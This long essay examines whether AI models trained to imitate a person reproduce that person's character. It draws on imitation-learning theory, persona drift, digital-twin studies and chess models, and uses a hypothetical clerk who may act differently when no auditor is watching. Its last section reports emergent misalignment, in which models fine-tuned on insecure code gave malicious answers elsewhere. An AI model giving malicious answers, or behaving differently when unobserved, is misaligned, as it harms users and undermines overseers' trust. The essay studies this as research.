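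Some philosophers object to describing such cases as masking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen hold that a glass in packing material is disposed to break when struck without the packing, not simply when struck. On their view, an employer should ask what the clerk would do with an auditor and what the clerk would do without one, rather than whether the clerk is dishonest. These more specific questions are clearer, but the employer can still answer only the first from the archive.

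It also matters whether whatever restrains a tendency is part of the person. Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* against explaining people's failures to follow a rule as the masking of a disposition to follow it, because some of the interfering dispositions are intrinsic to the person and fairly permanent. By similar reasoning, a clerk whose conscience always overcomes a passing wish to steal doesn't have a masked disposition to steal. The conscience is part of the clerk's character and, unlike the auditor, goes with the clerk to the new job. Yet an archive of audited decisions could look the same whether conscience or the auditor prevented the thefts.

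Good tendencies can also go unrecorded. Turyn (2026) argues in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* that when neuroscientists manipulate people's reasoning, the manipulation masks their rational abilities. More ordinarily, a clerk who would report a corrupt director may never have worked for one. The absence of such a report from the clerk's archive is weak evidence of cowardice, but an imitator trained on that archive has no example of courage to copy.

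### What varied records can settle

Some records of behavior rule out far more than others, so the problem is less hopeless than the counting argument suggests. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out exactly how much an observer can infer. The paper is about AI systems, but its theorems apply to any agent that chooses whatever it expects to work best and is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer sees the agent's situations, choices and results, then tries to rule out at least one choice the agent might make in a changed environment.

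In their main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and doctors then want to use it for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two sets of beliefs about such patients fit all of the system's earlier behavior exactly. Under one, the first treatment would work for 20 percent of them and the second for 80 percent. Under the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the system would choose for them.

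Bellot and his coauthors prove that observing the agent in several environments narrows what it might do in a new one. But if the observer knows only that something will change, and not how, no amount of earlier behavior rules out any choice. The range of possible choices also widens if the agent pursues a close substitute for the outcome the observer measures. An employer should therefore specify how the new job will differ and observe the clerk in jobs that differ in the same ways. Since people don't always choose what they expect to work best, the clerk will be harder to predict than the agents in these theorems.

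More data helps only if the right things vary. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on two tasks, each recorded from its own camera angle. When asked for the second task from the first task's angle, the robot often performed the first task, and its success rate on such new combinations was only 20 percent. Adding recordings of a third task from both angles raised that rate to 75 percent. In a simulation, however, increasing the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 while tying each angle to one task reduced success to zero.

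They also calculate how strongly something irrelevant, such as the camera angle, reveals something relevant, such as the task. For two batches of recordings that have neither angles nor tasks in common, the association is

$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety of tasks and angles within the batches, measured in bits. With one task and one angle in each batch, $C$ is 0 and the association is 1, so the angle reveals the task perfectly. If each batch has four tasks and four angles in every combination, $C$ is 8 and the association falls to .33. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) cites a related result by Kawata and colleagues, in which low-diversity data led a transformer, the usual type of language model, to learn a shortcut, while high-diversity data led it to learn a mechanism that generalized.

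Adding unaudited travel claims to the clerk's archive of audited supply orders would add the wrong kind of variety, because one could tell from the type of request whether an auditor was watching. The employer would do better to leave a random sample of each type unaudited and tell the clerk which ones.

### What pretraining adds

The best reply to the counting argument is that a language model starts out treating some of the policies that fit the archive as more likely than others. Most of those policies approve and query new requests in patterns that no person would follow. Marks and colleagues defend the view that pretraining has already taught the model which traits tend to go together. *Story Imprinting* (2026) explains that, on this view, the fine-tuning examples serve as evidence about the persona, and training moves the model toward the persona that best explains them.

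In the earlier example, such knowledge changes the starting odds. If 95 percent of people who write like the clerk are honest even when unaudited, the odds that the clerk is too start at 19 to 1. After 1,000 audited decisions the odds are unchanged, but ten honest unaudited ones raise them to about 670 to 1. The clerk's emails may also contain more evidence than the approvals do. An email that returns an overpayment nobody else had noticed amounts to an honest unaudited decision, and a language model might well recognize it as one.

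The accuracy of these expectations depends on what the model learned them from. Hartshorne and May's tests of honesty in schoolchildren correlated with one another at only about .26, so a model with accurate expectations about people would give honesty in one setting only modest weight when predicting honesty in another. If a model has learned to predict more consistency than that, perhaps from fiction, its imitation of the clerk may be more reliably honest than the clerk is, and so would not reproduce the clerk's character.

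## How an imitator's own errors lead it into unfamiliar situations

Even an imitator that has learned the right rule from the clerk's archive will sometimes make mistakes, and a single mistake, such as approving an inflated quote, can lead to requests unlike any in the archive.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a human player. The track floats in space, and a good player rarely gets near the edge, so the recordings mostly show how to steer from the middle. When the program steered slightly wrong, the kart moved toward the edge, where the program had few examples to follow. It then steered worse, and eventually the kart fell off. Recording more laps didn't help, because the laps were all very similar and taught the program little about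 recovering. Something similar happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so its imitator often got stuck right up against one.

### How fast errors can grow

The standard result is a 2010 theorem by Ross and Bagnell. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability, averaged over the steps of a run, that the imitator's action differs from the person's in the situations the person encounters. A run has $T$ steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the imitator's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the person's, then

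$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon = .001$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost can be as high as $T^2\varepsilon = 10$, while the maximum total cost of a run is 100. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil.

If all the slips happen at the first step, the expected loss reaches 10 steps. An average of .001 slips per step over 100 steps then means a 10 percent chance of slipping at the first step, and an imitator that slips there and never recovers loses all 100. If the slips are spread evenly, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps.

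The theorem makes no assumption about what the imitator does after a mistake, so its bound has to cover the worst case. Ross and colleagues prove a better bound for an imitator that has learned to recover. The bound requires that the imitator have an error rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. It also requires that a wrong action add at most $u$ to the total cost if the person takes over right afterward. Under these conditions, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$.

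| After a slip | Expected extra cost over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No recovery, all slips at the first step | 10 |
| No recovery, slips spread evenly | 4.9 |
| Recovery after one bad step ($u = 1$) | 0.1 |

$u$ depends on the job as well as the imitator. If the imitator orders too much printer paper, the clerk could send it back, so $u$ is small. If it wires the whole budget to a fraudster, even the clerk couldn't get the money back. In the worst case $u$ is as large as $T$, and the second bound is no better than the first. Auditors keep $u$ down by catching bad payments early, so removing the auditor makes ordinary mistakes do more harm, even if the imitator makes no more of them.

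### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' method for teaching recovery is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works like this:

1. Train an imitator on recordings of the person.
2. Let the imitator act, and save every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the version that performs best in a test.

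In early rounds, the person can also take control some of the time, so that a clumsy first imitator doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach. The training data gradually come to match the situations the imitator encounters. After enough rounds, at least one version of the imitator has an error rate, in the situations it reaches itself, close to the lowest that any single policy of its kind could achieve on all the collected data. In the racing game, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

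DAgger is demanding for the person, who must say what they would do in situations they didn't get into. This is fairly natural for steering, since the player can look at a picture of the track and move the joystick. The clerk's task is stranger. If the imitator has approved three inflated quotes and the supplier sends a fourth with the offer of a holiday, the clerk must say how they would respond to an offer they would never have received.

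Santana says the expert is asked whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done instead. The clerk may respond with good advice, which may differ from what the clerk would do if really offered the holiday. Similarly, the people who told Milgram that they would stop early might not have done so. DAgger could therefore produce an imitator that recovers well from its mistakes but is more honest than the clerk.

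This difficulty disappears when the expert is a model, because the action it gives when queried comes from the same policy as the action it would take. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used a large coding model to train two smaller ones to fix software. On a standard set of real bugs, the smaller student solved 22.9 percent after plain imitation of recordings of the teacher and 27.3 percent after DAgger. The larger student solved 23.4 percent after plain imitation and 29.8 percent after DAgger.

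They also measured how far the smaller student's token probabilities differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached itself. With plain imitation, this difference first fell from about .27 to .10, then rose to .126, so further training on the teacher's recordings made the student less like the teacher in those situations. With DAgger, the difference stayed near .10.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a related method, in which the expert model takes over at a random point in the student's work and finishes the job. An employer could do the same by handing the clerk the imitator's inbox without warning. The clerk would then face a real situation instead of a hypothetical one, although the earlier mistakes would be the imitator's.

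### Later theory

For more than a decade, the $T^2$ bound made plain behavioral cloning look much worse than methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the gap is often smaller. The older theorem takes the error rate as given, whereas they worked out how much error remains after training on $n$ recorded runs. Their result applies to cloning with the usual logarithmic score. In the most favorable case, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

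$$\text{extra cost} \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest total penalty possible in a run, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network could represent. The length of the run matters only through $R$.

The proof limits the chance that the imitator and the person act differently at least once in a run. Until they do, they have been in the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control, and recordings of the person are enough to limit it. Suppose a set of recordings guarantees that the chance is at most 10 percent. The expected loss is then at most 10 in a run of 100 steps. In runs of 200 steps, the same number of recordings gives the same 10 percent, so the expected loss is at most 20. The older bound, with its error rate fixed at .001, would rise from 10 to 40.

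The favorable case has three conditions. The network must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Some setting of those parameters must reproduce the person exactly, and the person must always act the same way in the same situation. The last two conditions probably don't hold for the clerk.

A clerk who approves nine of ten nearly identical requests looks random to the imitator. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed can again grow with $T^2$, unless single actions have only limited effects on later performance. Collecting more labels from the expert, as in DAgger, doesn't improve this worst case. It can still help when, for instance, a person's first move is hard to imitate but correcting a bad first move is easy.

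If the clerk relied on telephone calls that the archive omits, no policy that reads only the archive can match the clerk exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied imitators that can't represent their target, and listed hidden information as one possible cause. They prove that ordinary next-token training can then produce a model that is worse than the best one available by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Any objective that adds up a separate score for each token has this problem. Methods that avoid it exist in theory but take too much computation to be practical.

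Foster and colleagues' own experiments also gave mixed results. Imitators of a simulated walker or an Atari player did no worse on longer runs. But in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, performance fell as the strings got longer, apparently because longer strings required a more complex policy.

Robots have a harder version of the problem because their actions are continuous. A steering angle can take any value, so an imitator almost never matches the expert exactly, and a guarantee that requires exact matches is useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. An error that grows by 5 percent per step, for example, is 131 times larger after 100 steps. Their proof uses two systems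 that look the same in the recordings, but a correction that steadies one destabilizes the other.

This result applies to imitators that respond smoothly and predictably to each new situation. An imitator can avoid exponential growth in its errors by committing to several actions before looking again, which roboticists call action chunking, or by learning from recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analyze both remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They widen the range by adding noise to the expert's actions so that the recordings include recoveries. If the system is unstable to begin with, however, no method that only watches the expert can prevent exponential growth.

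Emails and approvals are discrete, so the clerk's imitator is closer to the cases that Foster and Rohatgi studied. But all these guarantees compare the imitator with the person in the same job, so they don't cover the move to an unaudited budget.

### Drift in conversation

A language model's earlier replies become part of the text it responds to, so one out-of-character reply can make another more likely. Researchers call a gradual move away from an assigned character "persona drift." *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which a model talking to itself drifted significantly within eight rounds.

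An imitator may also drift out of character as a conversation gets longer, even if every reply so far has been in character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes Li's hypothesis that a persona prompt loses influence as the conversation grows and other text outweighs it. One could test this by replacing the model's earlier replies with the real person's. If the persona still faded, the cause would be the conversation's length rather than the model's errors.

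Models assigned a persona tend to drift back toward their default character. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models' scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the assigned character's over the conversation and toward those of the same model with no persona. Models can also drift from their default character, depending on the topic. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested three models in conversations of up to 15 turns and found that they drifted only slightly from the usual assistant persona in coding and writing, but much more in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

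Fine-tuning on a person's own words seems to help. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) used language models to simulate the real participants in appeals court hearings, school board meetings and district council sessions. Some models were given only a detailed prompt, while others were also fine-tuned on transcripts. A classifier trained on real speech then guessed which participant each simulated remark came from. Merrill and Srivastava compared its accuracy in the first and last tenths of each simulation.

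Accuracy rose or fell by an average of .128 with prompts alone and .080 with fine-tuning. It changed less with fine-tuning in 12 of 18 comparisons. The biggest differences came from the court hearings, where accuracy changed as follows ("tags" are labels for what a remark does, such as asking a question).

| Model | Prompt only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, with tags | −.448 | +.127 |
| GPT-OSS, without tags | −.383 | −.034 |
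| Qwen, with tags | −.302 | +.160 |
| Qwen, without tags | −.353 | +.109 |

Three of the four fine-tuned models became more recognizable as the hearing went on, whereas compounding errors would have made them less so. Merrill and Srivastava suggest this happened because the training examples all included earlier dialogue. A simulation starts with almost none, so the opening may be the least familiar part for these models.

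*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained by imitation tend to drift from their personas in long dialogues, and that reinforcement learning helps models keep to them. Reinforcement learning trains a model on dialogues it produced, so, like DAgger, it covers situations that the model's own behavior creates.

### Drifting away or never having had it

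A model can keep a steady character throughout a conversation without ever resembling the target person. In the same meeting simulations, the Llama model with only a prompt hardly drifted, with average changes of −.04 and +.01, but the classifier linked its remarks to the right participant only 18 to 20 percent of the time. Random guessing among the six to eight participants would be right 13 to 17 percent of the time, so Llama had little resemblance to lose. GPT-OSS must have resembled its targets a good deal at the start of the court hearings, since its accuracy fell by .448.

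Many measures of consistency can't distinguish these cases. *SPASM* (2026) asks a model the same questions about its persona before each turn, outside the conversation, and compares the answers with those it gave at the start. This isolates drift well, but a model that was wrong about the person from the start and never changed would get a perfect score. A rise in a consistency score is also hard to interpret when the target isn't a real individual. In *EduPersona*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning improved long-term consistency by 14.9 percent on average, but their personas were ten general student types, such as highly extraverted or barely conscientious students.

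To check the clerk's imitator for both problems, an employer could give it and the clerk the same sample requests before it starts work, then test the imitator again every week. If their responses differed in the first test, that would mean training never captured that part of the clerk's behavior, while a difference that appeared only later would suggest drift. Clearing the imitator's memory of earlier emails might reverse the drift, although suppliers would still remember which inflated quotes it had approved.

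## Language models built to imitate particular people

Researchers have compared more than 3,000 people with language models that imitate them. They call such a model a digital twin if it has extensive data about one real person and answers questions as that person would. Most twins get the person's data in a prompt, without fine-tuning.

### Interviews and questionnaires

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words. A language model then used each person's transcript to answer questions as that person from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. The participants took the survey themselves, then repeated it two weeks later,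 because people don't always give the same answers twice. In the first version of the study, the model matched people's answers 85 percent as often as people matched their own.

A second set of twins had a similar score. The data set *Twin-2K-500*, which Olivier Toubia and colleagues published in 2025, contains more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Twins built from it predicted answers the researchers had held back with 72 percent accuracy, which was 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers on a retest.

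These ratios look better than they are because a model can score well without using any information about the person. In a 2026 revision of their study, Park and colleagues report that people repeated their own survey answers 79.5 percent of the time. Predicting the sample's most common answer for every participant was right 59.3 percent of the time, which is 75 percent of the retest figure. A score of 85 is therefore less than halfway from this baseline of 75 to 100, the score for matching people's answers as often as they repeat them.

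### New questions for the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much harder test, run at Columbia University by a team that included people who had built Twin-2K-500. The team pointed out that both earlier studies relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which might have been described in the models' pretraining data. They also noted that outsiders couldn't check how closely the first study's interviews overlapped with its test questions, because the data weren't public.

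The researchers invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The studies covered subjects such as sharing news, hiring by algorithm, online privacy and luxury goods. Before collecting any data, the researchers registered 164 outcomes and their main measures of performance. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of one person's earlier answers in its prompt. It took the same surveys as that person, with the same versions of any questions that varied between participants. *Science Advances* has since published the study, according to Scimex's news release *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

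Accuracy here means 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with distance measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or .833. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's across participants.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
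|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | .748 | .197 |
| 14 demographic facts | .746 | .145 |
| No personal data | .734 | .080 |
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | .629 | .001 |

The difference between .748 and .746 could easily be chance, so adding more than 480 answers to the 14 demographic facts did not measurably improve a model's accuracy. Even compared with no personal data, the full record brought a twin's answers less than a tenth of a point closer to the person's on a 7-point scale.

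The extra answers made the twins slightly better at distinguishing between people. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of .197 means that when one twin gives a higher answer than another, the person it imitates also gives the higher answer about 56 percent of the time. With demographics alone, the figure is 55 percent. The correlation without personal data is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

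*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) calculates how far such a correlation could reduce the number of people a researcher needs to survey. Under ideal conditions, the proportional reduction is roughly the square of the correlation. A correlation of .197 would therefore reduce the number by about 4 percent, or 39 people in a survey of 1,000.

Some of this weakness comes from the task, since even a perfectly measured trait level predicts a single act poorly, and a single survey answer is not much easier to predict. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same personal data plus up to 650 other participants' actual answers to the question. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers stayed below .29. The twins did about as well as that model when it was trained on 180 people's answers, which is respectable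 because they were given none. Answers to the 500 questions may not reveal much about how someone will answer an unrelated one.

### Accuracy without individuality

A model can be fairly accurate without distinguishing one person from another. Suppose people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7. A model that always answers 4 is off by 1.7 points on average, for an accuracy of .71. One that answers at random is off by 2.3 points on average, for an accuracy of .62. If people's answers bunch around the middle, always answering 4 does even better.

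A twin can also become more individual without becoming more accurate. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate how little control they feel they have, one answering 2 out of 7 and the other 4. A model that has only demographics might answer 3 for both, missing each by 1 point. Twins given the full record might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by 1 point each but put the two people in the right order. Similarly, with the real ratings, the full record raised the correlation from .105 to .555 but accuracy only from .892 to .907.

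*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem in personality questionnaires. Low average error often didn't show that a model had captured the individual, because many models' answers stayed close to their predictions for people in general. GPT-4, an older model, was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

Correlations can also mislead, depending on what they compare. The first version of the interview study correlated each twin's answers with the person's across questions, while the Columbia study took one question at a time and correlated the answers across people. Correlating across questions produces much higher correlations because nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions and low answers to others.

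To see how much difference this makes, write a person's answer to question $q$ as $m_q + d_q$, where $m_q$ is the average answer to that question and $d_q$ is how far this person departs from it. Let a model answer $m_q$ for everybody. If the departures are unrelated to the averages, the model's correlation with this person across questions is

$$\frac{\sigma_m}{\sqrt{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_d^2}}$$

where $\sigma_m$ is the spread of the averages and $\sigma_d$ the spread of the person's departures. If the two spreads are equal, the correlation is .71. If the averages vary twice as much as the departures, it is .89. Yet the model has learned nothing about this person, and on any single question it can't predict who will answer higher than whom.

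In the 2026 revision, predictions from models given only demographic data had a correlation of .73 with the pattern of participants' five main personality traits. But their average error was .65 points on a 5-point scale, the same as predicting the sample's average scores for everyone.

The clerk's employer could easily mistake a model of a typical clerk for a model of this one. A model of a typical clerk would query the outrageous requests and approve the printer paper, so its decisions would correlate well with the real clerk's across the inbox. To find out whether an imitator has learned anything about this clerk, the employer should check whether it predicts this clerk's decisions better than it predicts other clerks' decisions on the same requests.

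### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins' answers differed from people's. The first is that the twins were too much alike, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full twin's answer was .252 of the scale away from the person's answer, but only .175 away from the answer the same model gave without personal data.

The twins also relied on stereotypes, since a full twin's answers were even closer (.132) to those of a model given only the person's demographics. These comparisons somewhat exaggerate both problems, because a person's answers contain chance variation that even a perfect twin couldn't reproduce, and two versions of one model share many tendencies.

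Third, the twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and more accepting of hiring algorithms and targeted advertising. According to a summary by the Columbia lab DAPLab, richer descriptions of a person made the results more progressive.

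Finally, the twins' answers were too rational and too well informed, and tended to be perfect on factual questions that people got wrong. One experiment tested the default effect, which is people's tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected. The human participants showed the effect when choosing a green energy plan but not when deciding about organ donation, while their twins did the reverse. The model's training data probably included the result of a famous experiment on defaults in organ donation.

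The study of news sharing had a similar result. Earlier research had found that prompting people to think about accuracy made them more selective about sharing false headlines. In the new study, the prompts worked on the twins but had no reliable effect on the 1,003 participants. In both cases, the twins, unlike the actual people, responded to a changed situation as published research would predict.

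This is a bad sign for the clerk's imitator, since much published writing describes what an honest employee does when nobody is checking. The twins' answers also correlated less with people's answers on questions with a socially desirable answer, and the twins seemed to give that answer more often. An imitator of a dishonest clerk might well sound honest about the unaudited budget.

### The twin-builders' 2026 results

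Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did significantly better than GPT-4.1. Their best setup was GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero, which raised the average correlation to .232. A summary a tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

Park and colleagues replied with better results in their 2026 revision. Using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, they compared twins given different kinds of data and added many of the Columbia team's tests. For the survey twins, they left the questions being predicted out of the prompt, and they dropped test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. The last column below shows each figure divided by people's retest accuracy.

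| Basis for the answers | Accuracy on the General Social Survey | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Twins given only demographics predicted people's answers hardly better than guessing the most common answer. Twins given the combined data closed two-thirds of the gap between that guess and the consistency of people's own answers. They also agreed with the person more often than with a generic version of the model that had no personal data, a test the Columbia twins had failed. They matched the person on 73 percent of questions and the generic model on 64 percent, while twins given only demographics matched the person on 61 percent and the generic model on 75 percent.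 The twins given the combined data also showed almost no political slant.

The studies' results may differ because the newer model is better at using personal data, or because the questions were easier to answer from the data. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly state the answer to about one survey question in ten and provide a basis for inferring about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The Columbia studies asked about things like digital certificates for luxury products, and answers to such questions are harder to infer from an earlier questionnaire.

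Two-hour life-story interviews improved predictions of what people would say about politics and religion, but not of their choices involving money. Participants played five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much of a sum to give to another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was .27 with demographics and .29 with interviews and survey answers combined. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of .28, and participants' own choices differed by .21 when they were retested. The twins given interviews and survey answers were no less prone to overly rational play than those given demographics.

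### What fine-tuning adds

The Columbia team also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Twin-2K-500, which didn't improve its predictions. Each training example contained the whole questionnaire with the answers hidden, followed by one participant's answers. The researchers trained a single model on these examples rather than cloning one individual's behavior, so the model could learn how a person's answers tend to go together but not the character of a particular participant. It still needed the person's record in its prompt.

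Park and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, again using other people's data. They trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B to predict participants' survey answers from their interviews and other responses, then tested it on participants it hadn't seen. Its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent. A version trained with demographics alone reached only 62.2 percent, so most of the benefit came from learning how to use detailed personal information. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model's error was .24, lower than that of any prompted twin, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

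Neither experiment shows what happens when a model trains on one person's own record. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser came closer in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Twenty-five experts on his work tried to pick his answer out of the five and succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

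GPT-3 was primitive by today's standards, so a current model would probably fool more experts. But fooling an expert only requires an answer that Dennett might have given. A model could give such an answer to every question and still differ from what he actually said. The meeting simulations that became more recognizable after fine-tuning on transcripts have the same limitation, because a classifier can recognize a school board member's way of speaking without any information about how that member would vote.

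A model can also match a person's choices without imitating their style. When Park and colleagues turned the interviews into bullet points, which kept the facts but removed people's own wording, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent. Almost everything that helped predict people's answers was in what they had told the interviewer rather than how they had said it. So even if the clerk's imitator writes emails that sound exactly like the clerk, they would be poor evidence that it will make the clerk's decisions.

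### Individual chess players

Chess is a cleaner test of predicting choices because every move is a recorded decision, and there may be thousands of games by one player. The imitator also sees the same board the player saw, so the record leaves out little that matters. Soon after the opening, most games reach a position the player has never faced.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, started with Maia, a neural network trained to predict the moves of human players in general, which it does correctly about half the time. They then fine-tuned copies of Maia on the games of individual players. This is behavioral cloning of one person, starting from a model of the population. Each copy predicted its own player's moves significantly better than Maia did. The copies could also help identify who had played a set of games, because the player's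 own copy tended to predict the moves best.

In an earlier paper, *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2021), the same group trained a different network to recognize players from 100 of their games. They hid the first 15 moves of each game so that the network couldn't rely on players' favorite openings. It still picked the right player out of about 3,000 candidates 86 percent of the time. So some of a player's individual style persists in positions the player has never seen.

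This is the best evidence that an imitator can carry a person's way of choosing beyond the exact situations in the record. But a new chess position is new only in a limited sense, because the rules, pieces and goal are always the same. Recognizing a player from 100 games also combines evidence from many moves, so it doesn't show that the player's next move is easy to predict. A more informative test would be to train a model on a player's fast games and have it predict their moves in slow ones, where time pressure no longer explains the mistakes.

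### When the subject changes

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested twins on subjects missing from the person's data. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and asked how various changes, such as keeping camera footage for only two days, would affect their opinions. Models had to predict people's current beliefs and their opinions after each change. For the second task, a prediction counted as correct if it was within 1 point on a 5-point scale or 2 points on a 10-point scale.

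The first three rows of the table show results for the model GPT-4o.

| Basis for the prediction | Current beliefs | Opinions after a change |
|---|---|---|
| The person's data on the same subject | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The person's data on another subject | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| Demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| The person, two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

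Data on the same subject improved the prediction of current beliefs by 16 points over demographics, but data on another subject improved it by only 0.1 points. For opinions after a change, same-subject data improved prediction by 23 points and other-subject data by 5 points, and with the other-subject data the model was barely ahead of random guessing. Always guessing the most common answer did better in both cases, but that requires other participants' answers, which the model didn't have.

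Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic instead of following how a particular person reasons. That is plausible, but someone's views on zoning might reveal very little about their views on cameras, in which case even the best possible model would do badly. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how well any method can predict a person's views on one topic from their views on the other. The study is also small, and the retest figures come from only 13 people.

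Even with data on the right subject, the models were poor at predicting whether an opinion would change. On healthcare, GPT-4o got this right only 49 percent of the time, though it was 89 percent accurate about the direction of a change once it had detected one. Longer interviews improved predictions of current beliefs but made almost no difference to predictions of how opinions would change. In the default and news-sharing experiments, the twins also misjudged how people respond to a change in the situation.

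None of these studies directly measures whether a twin has the person's if-then profile. The Columbia correlations mix the profile with overall trait level, since a twin that reflected only someone's overall generosity would get some credit on every question about generosity. Researchers could test for the profile directly by applying the summer camp study's method to both people and their twins and comparing each twin's profile with the person's. They could then leave one kind of situation out of the twin's data and check whether the twin still matches the person in that kind of situation.

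Park and colleagues suggest an explanation for the failure in the economic games: interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. They cite research in which the prospect of a better reputation increased generosity more among relatively selfish people than among those already inclined to share. They propose giving the twins a separate measure of how people weigh their own gains against other people's, then testing whether the twins can predict who stays generous when there is no reputation to gain.

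## Whether a character trained in one domain spreads to others

In the opinion study, data on one subject barely helped the twins predict a person's views on another. But fine-tuning can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of its examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code, and the models began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It is strong evidence that a character can spread from one domain to others, although the character here didn't belong to any particular person.

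### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley's training set had 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It didn't arise when the models trained on secure code, or on insecure code requested for an educational purpose. The second comparison is more informative, because flawed code had no broad effect when there was an innocent reason to write it. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about whoever wrote them.

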